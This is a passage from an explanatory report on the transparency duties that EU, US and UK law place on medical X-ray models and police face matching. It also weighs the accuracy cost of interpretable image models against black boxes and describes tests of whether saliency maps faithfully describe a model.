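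Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider has to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and any ability to explain outputs "where applicable". A company that reports its X-ray model's error rates but provides no heatmaps could therefore argue that it has complied. Article 13 requires the company to give this information to the hospital but does not mention the patient.

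Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. A radiologist must be able to understand the model's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. She should take account of "the interpretation tools and methods available" when interpreting the output, but this does not oblige the provider to offer any. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

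*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes very different ways an inspector could check such oversight. A simple checklist could confirm that the hospital has named and trained an overseer. An empirical study could measure whether the overseer catches the model's mistakes, but it would cost much more. Only the study would detect a radiologist who is fully qualified but approves whatever the model suggests.

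Only Article 86 gives the affected person a direct right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A police force might satisfy this by writing that a face search produced a man's name, an officer compared the photographs and a witness picked him out. That explanation wouldn't cover how the network compared the faces, but it would give him a good deal of information he could use. BEUC wants a stronger reading, in which the information must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

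Article 86 does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. But Annex III lists systems for triaging patients in emergency care, and a model that decides which emergency X-rays a doctor reads first might count as one. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. According to a legal opinion from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, it therefore matters only where the GDPR gives no such right. That could make it more important to suspects than to bank customers, because the GDPR does not govern police investigations.

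### The new dates

Most of the duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. In July 2026 the EU postponed both with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the position for the two running cases.

| Rule | X-ray model | Police face matching |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Since May 2018 | Not applicable, because a separate directive covers police data |
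| AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | From 2 August 2028 | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Not applicable unless Annex III also lists the use | From 2 August 2026 according to the text, but arguably from 2 December 2027 |

It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The EU postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives 2 August 2026 as the date for all remaining provisions that the new regulation did not postpone, which would include Article 86. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A police force could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A suspect who wants an explanation before then could reply that Article 86 refers to a list that is already public,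 but may have to persuade a court to accept this.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its start date, unless the maker later changes the design significantly. One sale exempts the whole model line, so a company could sell an X-ray model once in July 2028 and go on selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline should apply to most police software and at least some of the models in public hospitals.

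The rules for medical devices could change again. During the negotiations, committees of the European Parliament proposed moving these devices to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk duties. The amending regulation moved only machinery, as the law firm Reed Smith confirms in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. But it also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already gives equal protection, so that some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, can be limited.

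A separate proposal from December 2025 to revise the device laws would make the same change that Parliament's committees wanted. AI devices would no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific rules later, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center in *AI in Medicine*. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), the law firm Taylor Wessing expects the EU to settle the question mainly through this revision. A hospital that signs a five-year contract today cannot be sure which transparency duties will apply to its supplier when the contract ends.

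### What a European patient and suspect would receive

Suppose a model in a French hospital flags a patient's X-ray for pneumonia and the radiologist agrees. The patient can ask for her personal data, which should include the score, since the Court of Justice held that the Austrian woman could obtain the credit profile that the company had generated about her. But if the radiologist studied the film and reached her own view, the decision was not solely automated, so the GDPR does not clearly entitle the patient to an explanation of the model's logic. The patient has a better claim to one if the radiologist simply accepted the flag.

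This may be less perverse than it looks, because a careful doctor can explain her own reasons to the patient. A more serious gap is that the patient may never know a model was used, and so may not know to ask. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. Ordinary X-ray models are not listed there, so the Act has no equivalent of Rodriguez's rule for them.

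A suspect in Robert Dillon's position would have more protection against the police acting on a match, but little more information. Under Article 26, police who use face recognition to search recorded images for a particular suspect must get approval, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or another authority whose decision a court can review. They don't need approval to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, which probably includes searching with footage of the crime itself. In either case, police cannot make a decision that legally harms the suspect "based solely" on the match. They must record each search in the police file, and regulators can ask to see the record.

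The Act does not give the suspect the same access. It leaves the duty to inform him to the directive on police data, which lets countries delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. Article 86 could entitle him to an account of the part the search played, subject to any exceptions in national law. He would most want the probe photograph, the full candidate list with scores, and the software's error rate on images of that quality, but none of these rules explicitly guarantees them. He may get some of them under ordinary criminal procedure once his lawyer sees the case file, but by then he may have spent time in custody.

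### American and British rules

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, jointly published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*. The principles define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, is clearly communicated to the people who need it, including patients. The regulators thus treat an explanation of the logic as useful but optional, and the principles are not binding.

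The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices was more specific. It recommended that labelling state that a device uses AI, describe its inputs and outputs, report its performance and list its known limitations. It also included an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose and test results. This information can help a hospital choose a product, but the guidance does not require doctors to pass it on to patients.

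Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exemption. An X-ray model built from prototypes or named concepts therefore goes through the same FDA process as a black box, so the exemption gives companies no reason to prefer the interpretable design.

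American rules on police face searches come largely from states, cities and courts. Under a 2024 Maryland law, a match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, and prosecutors must tell the defence which systems and databases police searched. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court required more disclosure, ordering prosecutors to give a defendant information about the search that had pointed to him, including the software's error rates. Willie Allen Lynch had sought similar records in Florida without success. A suspect's chance of testing a match can therefore depend on the state where police arrest him.

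Bans on relying "solely" on a match leave a gap. Face-matching software finds people who look alike, so a witness who sees the top candidate in a line-up may choose him because of the same resemblance. Detroit's police closed part of this gap in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested after a face search. They agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows a match. Such a rule might have helped Dillon more than any explanation of the network.

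In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that a manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse South Wales Police from its own legal duty to check face recognition software for bias. The force had used the software live in public without satisfying itself that it was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data, for reasons the judges said they understood. The ruling therefore helps an auditor more directly than a suspect. Britain still had no statute specifically on police face recognition when the Home Office began consulting on one in December 2025.

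Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than the EU's GDPR does, but people must still receive information about a significant one and be able to contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a radiologist who really examines the film would again take the case outside the rule. A British patient might have more success with Rodriguez's argument, since the UK Supreme Court adopted a similar reasonable-patient test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015.

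### Faithful explanations and interpretable models

None of these laws expressly requires an explanation to be faithful to the model's computation. The Court of Justice's ruling comes closest, because it requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which would be false if the model did something else. Under that wording, a company that sends a patient a map of her lung when the score came from a scanner mark has not given her what the GDPR requires. The Vienna court had asked whether the woman in the case must be able to verify the explanation, but the reply dealt mainly with her right to check her own data. A regulator or court that received the model could test whether the explanation is faithful, but the ruling does not specify a test. The AI Act's wording is weaker still, since an explanation could be "clear and meaningful" to a patient and also wrong.

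None of these laws requires an image model to be interpretable by design, or bans black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well, as Rudin has proposed. Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain itself only "where applicable", which strongly suggests that the drafters did not mean to exclude black boxes, although one could argue that the article excludes them because no deployer can properly interpret their output.

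The strongest judicial statement against opacity is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), in which the Court of Justice considered software that compares airline passenger records with criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change those criteria without human review. It added that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, he may lose his right to an effective remedy in court. A suspect could make the same argument about a face match. But the Court was interpreting a directive that requires criteria fixed in advance, and the weights of a face-matching network normally stay fixed while police use it. The police could also answer that a suspect can show the match is wrong without understanding the network.

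## What interpretability costs in accuracy

Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would apply only where an interpretable model performed equally well, so its effect on image recognition depends on how often that happens. DARPA's chart, which shows a smooth trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, suggests that it is rare. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. She points out that the chart is not based on data, and she asks which algorithms could be used to reproduce it, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair.

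Rudin's own evidence comes mostly from tables of data. In Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors. However, COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it, so this result is weak evidence about deep networks. She and her colleagues also predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but the team made its predictions significantly more accurate by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again.

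### Why a constraint need not lower accuracy

For a small model such as a list of rules, Rudin writes the trade-off as a quantity that training should make as small as possible:

training error + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the extra training error someone would accept to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty for length, so the best list fits the training examples at least as well as before. The same is true of removing any constraint, including interpretability. The best model of any kind fits the training data at least as well as the best interpretable model, because the interpretable models are among the candidates.

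A hospital cares about new patients, though, and a model that fits the training data better can do worse on them. Suppose a black box misclassifies 2% of its training films and 15% of new ones, while a constrained model misclassifies 5% and 14%. The black box, being less constrained, has fit chance patterns in the training films that don't appear in new ones. A constraint improves accuracy on new films if it prevents this, but reduces accuracy if it stops the model from learning a real sign of disease. Only a test on new films can determine which effect is larger.

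Zimmermann and colleagues report that DINO-QPM, which classifies images using a few features from a large vision transformer, became more accurate after they constrained it. An unconstrained version with 512 features classified 78.1% of bird photographs correctly. After the researchers cut it to 50 features, assigned five to each species and retrained it with a penalty on scattered activity, it classified 88.3% correctly. They suggest that the penalty made the model focus on the bird instead of the background, although the second round of training may also have helped.

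The rule about training fit also assumes that the interpretable model is a restricted version of the black box, which is often untrue. ProtoPNet adds two layers and 2,000 prototypes to its backbone, and DINO-QPM adds a small network that the black box in the comparison lacks. Each is more constrained than the black box in one respect and more flexible in another, so an interpretable model can outperform the black box without contradicting the rule.

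A model belongs to Rudin's Rashomon set if its accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best model's. If the best model is 87% accurate and the chosen distance is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is at least 86% accurate. A hospital could not easily tell these models apart by accuracy, because a measured accuracy of 87% on 1,000 test films has a margin of error of about two points either way, though testing two models on the same films makes the comparison more precise.

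Models in the set can still give very different results for individual patients. Two models that are each right about 870 of 1,000 patients could be wrong about two groups of 130 that don't overlap. For a yes-or-no finding, they would give different answers for 260 patients. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because it gives experts more models to choose from. She expects a large and varied set to include some simple models. But she also says that sparsity among pixels makes no sense, so it is unclear what a "simple" image model would be. Only measurement can show whether the set for X-rays includes an interpretable model.

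### The measured gaps

The accuracy gap is a black box's accuracy minus that of an interpretable model with the same backbone, on the same data. The backbones must match because a newer one can add several points by itself. Chen and colleagues made six such comparisons for ProtoPNet, and Norrenbrock and colleagues used three datasets to test CHiQPM, which gives each class five of 50 features. In *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) added a concept bottleneck to networks that were already trained. They converted the networks' features into concept scores and classified images from those scores alone.

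| Interpretable model | Images | Backbone | Black box (%) | Interpretable (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Birds, cropped | VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | −1.5 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds, cropped | VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | −2.9 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds, cropped | DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 0.3 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds, cropped | DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 2.1 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds, cropped | ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 3.1 |
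| ProtoPNet | Birds, cropped | ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 3.5 |
| CHiQPM | Birds | ResNet-50 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 1.3 |
| CHiQPM | Cars | ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 0.2 |
| CHiQPM | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.3 | 0.8 |
| DINO-QPM | Birds, uncropped | DINOv2 ViT-B | 87.9 | 88.3 | −0.4 |
| DINO-QPM | Cars | DINOv2 ViT-B | 91.7 | 94.0 | −2.3 |
| Added concept bottleneck | ImageNet | ViT-B | 80.6 | 78.5 | 2.1 |
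| Added concept bottleneck | ImageNet | ViT-L | 88.0 | 86.9 | 1.1 |

ProtoPNet's accuracy relative to the black boxes depended heavily on the backbone. It lost the most accuracy with the two ResNets and gained some with both VGG networks, which were the weakest black boxes in the test. The results are averages over three runs that varied little, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the pattern. For someone who wanted the best bird classifier, the gap was 2.1 points, since the strongest black box scored 82.3% and the strongest ProtoPNet scored 80.2%.

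BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, modified a ResNet-50 to add up evidence from small patches of an image without regard to their arrangement, so each patch's contribution could be calculated exactly. On ImageNet, the correct label was among its top five for 87.6% of images, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 in Shen and colleagues' tests. Ignoring the arrangement thus lowered accuracy by about five points. Böhle's B-cos networks could still use the arrangement, and he reported ImageNet accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks.

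For concept bottlenecks on the bird photographs, Shen and colleagues list accuracies of 75.9% for the original design with 112 concepts and 83.2% for a later one with 247. They do not give the accuracy of a black box with the same backbone for either, so the accuracy gap is unknown. Their own bottlenecks, which they do compare with such a black box, lose one to three points on ImageNet. Some of the accuracy these bottlenecks keep may come from leakage. Their ImageNet library has 4,751 text concepts, far more than the 768 features that a ViT-B produces, so the concept scores can easily carry information unrelated to their names.

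CHiQPM provides the best evidence that a strict constraint can reduce accuracy only slightly, because it covers ImageNet as well as two small datasets. Norrenbrock and colleagues say it keeps 99% of the black box's accuracy. The loss looks larger when expressed as errors. On bird images, the error rate rises from 13.4% to 14.7%, so the interpretable model makes nearly 10% more mistakes. On ImageNet, it makes about 3% more.

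Their tables also show how much accuracy depends on the way a constraint is imposed. An older technique, glm-saga, fits a sparse last layer to a finished network without retraining the rest, and with about five features per class its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 58.0%. A model whose features were selected with glm-saga before the network was retrained reached 72.7%, and CHiQPM reached 75.3%. Two later prototype models, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, trailed the ResNet-50 by 4.6 and 7.2 points on birds. An average gap for "interpretable models" would therefore mean little, because the designs differ more in accuracy from each other than the best of them does from a black box.

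Researchers can also use models with a fixed number of features to draw part of DARPA's chart from real data, with compactness on one axis. When Zimmermann and colleagues varied the total number of features and the number per class, accuracy changed by less than one point. A version with 40 features and four per class was exactly as accurate as the standard one. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that CHiQPM's advantage over the earlier QPM grew as they allowed fewer features. Accuracy can therefore stay almost constant over a wide range of compactness, but the shape of the curve depends on the design and the backbone. Fewer features make a model easier to read only if people understand each one, which compactness does not measure.

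### Comparisons that mislead

DINO-QPM scored higher than the black box on both datasets, but the black box was a weak baseline that used only a single weighted sum of the features in DINOv2's class token. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that it scored lower than in the original DINOv2 paper, where the evaluation could use up to four layers and add an average of the patch features. On cars, a black box that used the patch features reached 92.9%, which reduces DINO-QPM's advantage from 2.3 points to 1.1. It remains unknown whether DINO-QPM would beat the best possible black box built on DINOv2.

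Its results also got worse with a larger backbone. On birds, its accuracy was 88.3% with the medium-sized ViT-B and 86.5% with ViT-L, apparently because ViT-L's patches carry less information about the whole image. A black box can avoid this problem by using the class token. If the next generation of backbones has the same property, an interpretable design that matches a black box today could be less accurate than a black box when both use the new backbones.

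Cropping makes a task easier and can hide a model's weakness. Chen and colleagues cropped most of their photographs to the bird, using boxes that people had drawn, but hospitals do not get films with a box around the disease. On full photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.7% with VGG-19 and from 80.2% to 74.4% with DenseNet-121. Chen and colleagues do not give black-box results on full photographs for these backbones, so the gap between ProtoPNet and black-box models could be larger or smaller without cropping.

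Combining several networks raises accuracy, so a fair test would combine the black boxes too. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets, but their matched table compares only single networks. They say the combined model is still a scoring sheet, though it has 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. Other researchers can then repeat such figures without explaining that they come from combined networks. Shen and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 80.8% with 2,000 concepts, but Chen and colleagues reported that accuracy for three combined networks on full photographs. Individually, those networks scored between 72.7% and 75.7%.

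Much of the evidence also comes from the same two small image collections, one of birds and one of cars. The bird dataset has about 5,900 training images for 200 species, or about 30 per species. Both collections suit designs that look for distinctive parts, since a beak or a headlight is often enough to identify the species or car model. Pneumonia can appear as a faint haze without a clear edge, so a small accuracy gap on birds is weak evidence that the gap on X-rays would be small. Arya and colleagues' tests of B-cos networks on chest X-rays are closer to hospital use, and showed a gap of about two points on one dataset. None of these models does face matching, so there is no gap to report for that task.

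### Are more accurate models harder to understand?

DARPA's chart also implies that models become harder to understand as they improve. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring how well people understood the features inside six black-box vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose features from very large collections of data. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with text.

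The researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate each model's features, then chose those that mattered most to its decisions on 559 photographs. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responded, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to respond. A click on a spot where the feature's activation was average scored 50, and a click on the most active spot scored 100. For example, if the average activation was at the 60th percentile of all pixels, a click at the 90th percentile would score 50 + 50 × (90 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 87.5.

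The study analysed responses from 377 people who passed its quality checks. The supervised ViT-B scored 86 on localizability, which measures how well participants could locate a model's features. The four foundation models, all of similar size, scored from 71 (DINOv2) to 79.7 (CLIP). In a second task, people described features in their own words, and their descriptions agreed most for the supervised ViT-B. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its features worst. Supervised models often learn ImageNet's categories, so the use of ImageNet photographs may have favoured the two supervised models.

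Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, because none of their correlations with accuracy was statistically significant. This is a weak test because they had only six models, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.81 in either direction to count as significant by the usual method. More accurate models tended to score lower on localizability, which had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 with accuracy at dividing a scene into objects. These results are as consistent with a moderate trade-off as with no trade-off.

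Accuracy alone cannot explain how well people understand a model's features, though. DINOv2 and SigLIP were about as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet but scored roughly eight points lower for localizability. Understanding correlated at 0.91 with how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. Developers could try encouraging local features in training, although Colin and colleagues examined many correlations, and a few strong ones can arise by chance among six models.

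Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier method, in which people used example images to choose which of two new images activated a neuron more strongly. When the researchers replaced the examples with nearly uninformative ones, people should have been right half the time. Instead, they were right in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, partly by ruling out the wrong image. The earlier study had rated the ResNet-50 as more interpretable, by 83% to 80%, but measured from these baselines the vision transformer scores higher, by about 26 percentage points to 23.

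Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, studied model size instead of accuracy. They trained or adapted 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million weights, made attribution maps with five methods, and compared the maps with outlines of the disease or animal. One of their measures is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the outline, counting as many pixels as the outline contains. Of 90 comparisons between small and large networks from the same family, the largest network scored significantly higher in 11, a smaller one matched or beat it in 31, and 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the significant differences were tiny.

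Larger networks were often no more accurate either. For pneumothorax, the smallest ResNet had an AUC of 0.86, while the largest transformer had 0.80 after about ten times as much training time. The study is therefore good evidence against choosing a larger model to get better maps, but it does not show how maps change as accuracy rises.

The pneumothorax maps were poor. Between 0.9% and 3.3% of their top-ranked pixels fell inside the outlines. A random ranking would have scored about 1.4%, the average share of the image that the outlines covered. Cedro and Chlebus note that such small targets are easy to miss. But the networks may also have relied on something other than the air around the lung, or the maps may have failed to show what the networks relied on.

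Shen and colleagues report that more accurate networks are more interpretable, the opposite of a trade-off. They measure interpretability by the share of accuracy a classifier keeps when it uses concept scores instead of the original features. The ViT-B in the table keeps 97.4% (78.50/80.58), and the more accurate ViT-L keeps 98.7%. They calculate this share with many different numbers of concepts and combine the results into one score, which rose with accuracy on four datasets, most clearly among networks of the same type.

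This score is calculated from accuracy, so it does not measure whether anybody understands the concepts. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a network early in training gets a high score because both versions are equally bad. The calculation also includes settings that keep nearly all the concepts, which they say would overwhelm a person. If the finding holds for medical images, a hospital can still expect to lose less accuracy when it adds a concept layer to a stronger network.

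Training networks to raise a simplified version of the score improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.7% to 77.4%. Three newer networks gained at most half a point. The extra training included a second classifier, so the gains may not have come from making features interpretable.

The three studies can all be right because they measure different things. Colin and colleagues tested whether people could predict where a feature would respond. Cedro and Chlebus measured how closely a map matched an expert's outline, but not whether the map was faithful or helped anyone. Shen and colleagues measured how much accuracy a set of concepts preserves. Only the first study involved people trying to understand a model. Its results give some reason to think that popular foundation models are harder to understand than older supervised ones, but they do not show that greater accuracy was the cause.

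### When is a less accurate model worth using?

Suppose a hospital can choose between a black box with an error rate of 18.5% and an interpretable model with an error rate of 22.0%. These rates come from classifying birds with a ResNet-152, the comparison in which ProtoPNet lost the most accuracy. The interpretable model makes 35 more errors per 1,000 cases. It could still leave fewer errors after human review if its explanations help the reviewer catch over 35 more errors than they would with the black box.

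Let e be a model's error rate and c the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct. The two models leave equal numbers of errors when

e(interpretable) × (1 − c(interpretable)) = e(black box) × (1 − c(black box))

If reviewers catch none of the black box's errors, they must catch 35 of the interpretable model's 220 errors, or about 16%, for both models to leave the same number uncaught. If they catch 20% of the black box's errors, 148 remain, so they must catch 72 of the interpretable model's errors.

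| Share of black-box errors caught | Errors left per 1,000 cases | Share of the interpretable model's errors that reviewers must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 185 | 16% |
| 20% | 148 | 33% |
| 50% | 92.5 | 58% |
| 80% | 37 | 83% |

The explanations need to add 16 percentage points to the catch rate in the first row but only three in the last, because a good reviewer catches most of the extra errors anyway. The improvement needed is also smaller when the accuracy gap is smaller. If reviewers caught none of the black-box model's errors, they would have to catch about 9% of CHiQPM's errors on birds and 3% on ImageNet to close the gap. The calculation gives only the improvement needed and is not evidence that explanations help reviewers at all.

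Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, by overruling outputs that were correct. If o is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrule, the final error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

Suppose reviewers catch 20% of the black box's errors but also overrule 3% of its 815 correct outputs. That adds 24 errors to the 148 they miss, for a total of about 172. If they overrule the interpretable model's correct outputs at the same rate, they still need to catch about a third of its errors to match that total. But explanations might make reviewers more willing to disagree with the model, whether or not it is right. If they overrule 6% of its correct outputs, they must catch 43% of its errors. Its correct outputs outnumber its errors by more than three to one, so each additional percentage point of correct outputs overruled offsets the gain from catching about three and a half percentage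 points more of its errors.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Counting them equally makes sense for identifying birds, but a missed pneumothorax can kill a patient, while a false alarm may lead only to a second look. The following invented figures split the same totals into these two kinds of error.

| Per 1,000 films | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 35 | 25 |
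| False alarms | 150 | 195 |
| All errors | 185 | 220 |

The interpretable model misses ten fewer cases but raises 45 more false alarms, so it makes more errors overall. Before any review, it does less harm if a missed case is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Arya and colleagues' filtered B-cos networks showed a similar pattern for pneumonia. The hospital should check whether the advantage comes from the model's design or only from its threshold, because a black box with a lower threshold would also miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms. To compare the models fairly, the hospital can set both to the same false-alarm rate and count the cases each one misses.

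The break-even figures also assume that somebody reviews every output. If radiologists look closely only at films that the model flags, they can reject false alarms but will never see an explanation for a missed case. Explanations then cannot make up for an interpretable model's lower accuracy if its additional errors are mostly missed cases. Nor can they correct errors in a car that has to recognise a pedestrian in a fraction of a second, because nobody has time to review the output. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that interpretability is still valuable there, because engineers can test the model's reasoning before anyone uses it. To justify a 3.5-point accuracy gap, repairing the faults found in those tests would have to prevent at least 35 more errors per 1,000 cases than testing and repairing the black box would.

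## Whether explanations describe what the model does

An explanation that misdescribes a model can lead reviewers to accept the model's mistakes. How faithfully an explanation describes a model is hard to measure because nobody has the true explanation to compare it with. A radiologist's outline of a collapsed lung on an X-ray, for example, doesn't show which pixels a network used to detect it.

Researchers test indirectly whether an explanation describes what the network does, by damaging the network, hiding parts of the image, or building cases in which they know what the network relies on.

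### Why agreement with an expert is not enough

The easiest test compares a saliency map with a human annotation. In the pointing game, a map passes if its brightest point falls inside the outline an expert drew. Other localisation scores measure how much the map and the outline overlap.

Localisation scores measure plausibility. For the network that recognises pneumonia by the mark of a portable scanner, a faithful map highlights the corner of the film and fails the pointing game, while an unfaithful map that highlights the lung passes. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that their own localisation results have this limit, because even a faithful map will score badly if the classifier relies on an object's surroundings. A localisation score is therefore evidence of faithfulness only when someone has separately shown that the model uses the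 outlined region.

### Randomising the network

A saliency map that describes a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last layer down, and redrew the map at each stage. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If maps of CT scans stayed the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

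Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained network. Such a map can look convincing because a person would also look at the outlines of a bird or a rib.

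In maps made with integrated gradients, the shape of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative contributions changed almost at once. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map. A doctor who sees only the size of each contribution, not its sign, could mistake a randomised network's map for a trained one's.

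Passing the randomisation test shows only that an explanation map depends on the model's weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that maps of random noise easily score well, since one set of noise does not resemble the next. The test also gives higher scores to maps that change even when the randomisation has hardly affected the network's output.

Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed and did as well as plain gradients. Its maps highlighted the object that mattered and differed from a random network's. The result depends on the images, so a hospital should run the test on its own images. The test is still a useful filter because some newer methods fail it too. Shahbodaghkhan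 and colleagues found that maps based only on a network's activations barely changed when they randomised the classifier head.

### Deletion and insertion

A more direct test hides parts of the image in the order the map ranks them. If the map is faithful, hiding the top-ranked regions should lower the score quickly. Schinagl and colleagues define the deletion score as the average over all the steps:

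deletion score = (1/N) × [f(top 1 hidden) + f(top 2 hidden) + … + f(all N hidden)]

Here f is the model's probability for the chosen label, and a lower deletion score is better. The insertion score starts from a blank image and restores the regions in the same order, so a higher score is better.

The scanner-mark network gave a film a pneumonia score of 0.90. The score was 0.85 with only the mark visible, 0.20 with only the lung visible and 0.10 with neither. Suppose three other regions of the film have no effect on the score. Map A ranks the mark first and the lung second, while Map B ranks the lung first and the mark last.

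| Regions hidden or restored | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.34 |

A random order would average 0.43 for deletion and 0.59 for insertion. Map B does worse than random on both, although a radiologist would find it more sensible than the other map.

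The best method on one of the two scores may not be the best on the other. Gong and colleagues tested the maps they use to check written reasoning, measuring the model's score for its own caption on a scale where the full image scores 100 and a blank one 0. When they hid the top 5% of pixels in photographs, where a lower score is better, the score fell to 71 with their maps and 86 with Grad-CAM. When they instead added the top 15% of pixels to a blank image, where a higher score is better, it rose to 14 with their maps and 24 with a rival method called TAM.

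Some recent methods also use the test to make the map. Schinagl and colleagues train their explaining network on the deletion and insertion scores, and Gu and colleagues search for the regions that produce the strongest response in masked images. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a better starting point for the search raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889 for the same model and image. A high score for such a method partly shows that the optimisation worked. A fairer test would hide regions in a way the method did not use to make the map.

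The choice of replacement for a hidden region affects every method. Researchers use black, an average colour or a blurred copy of the image, and any of these can lower the score simply by making the image unlike those the model was trained on.

### The breast MRI study

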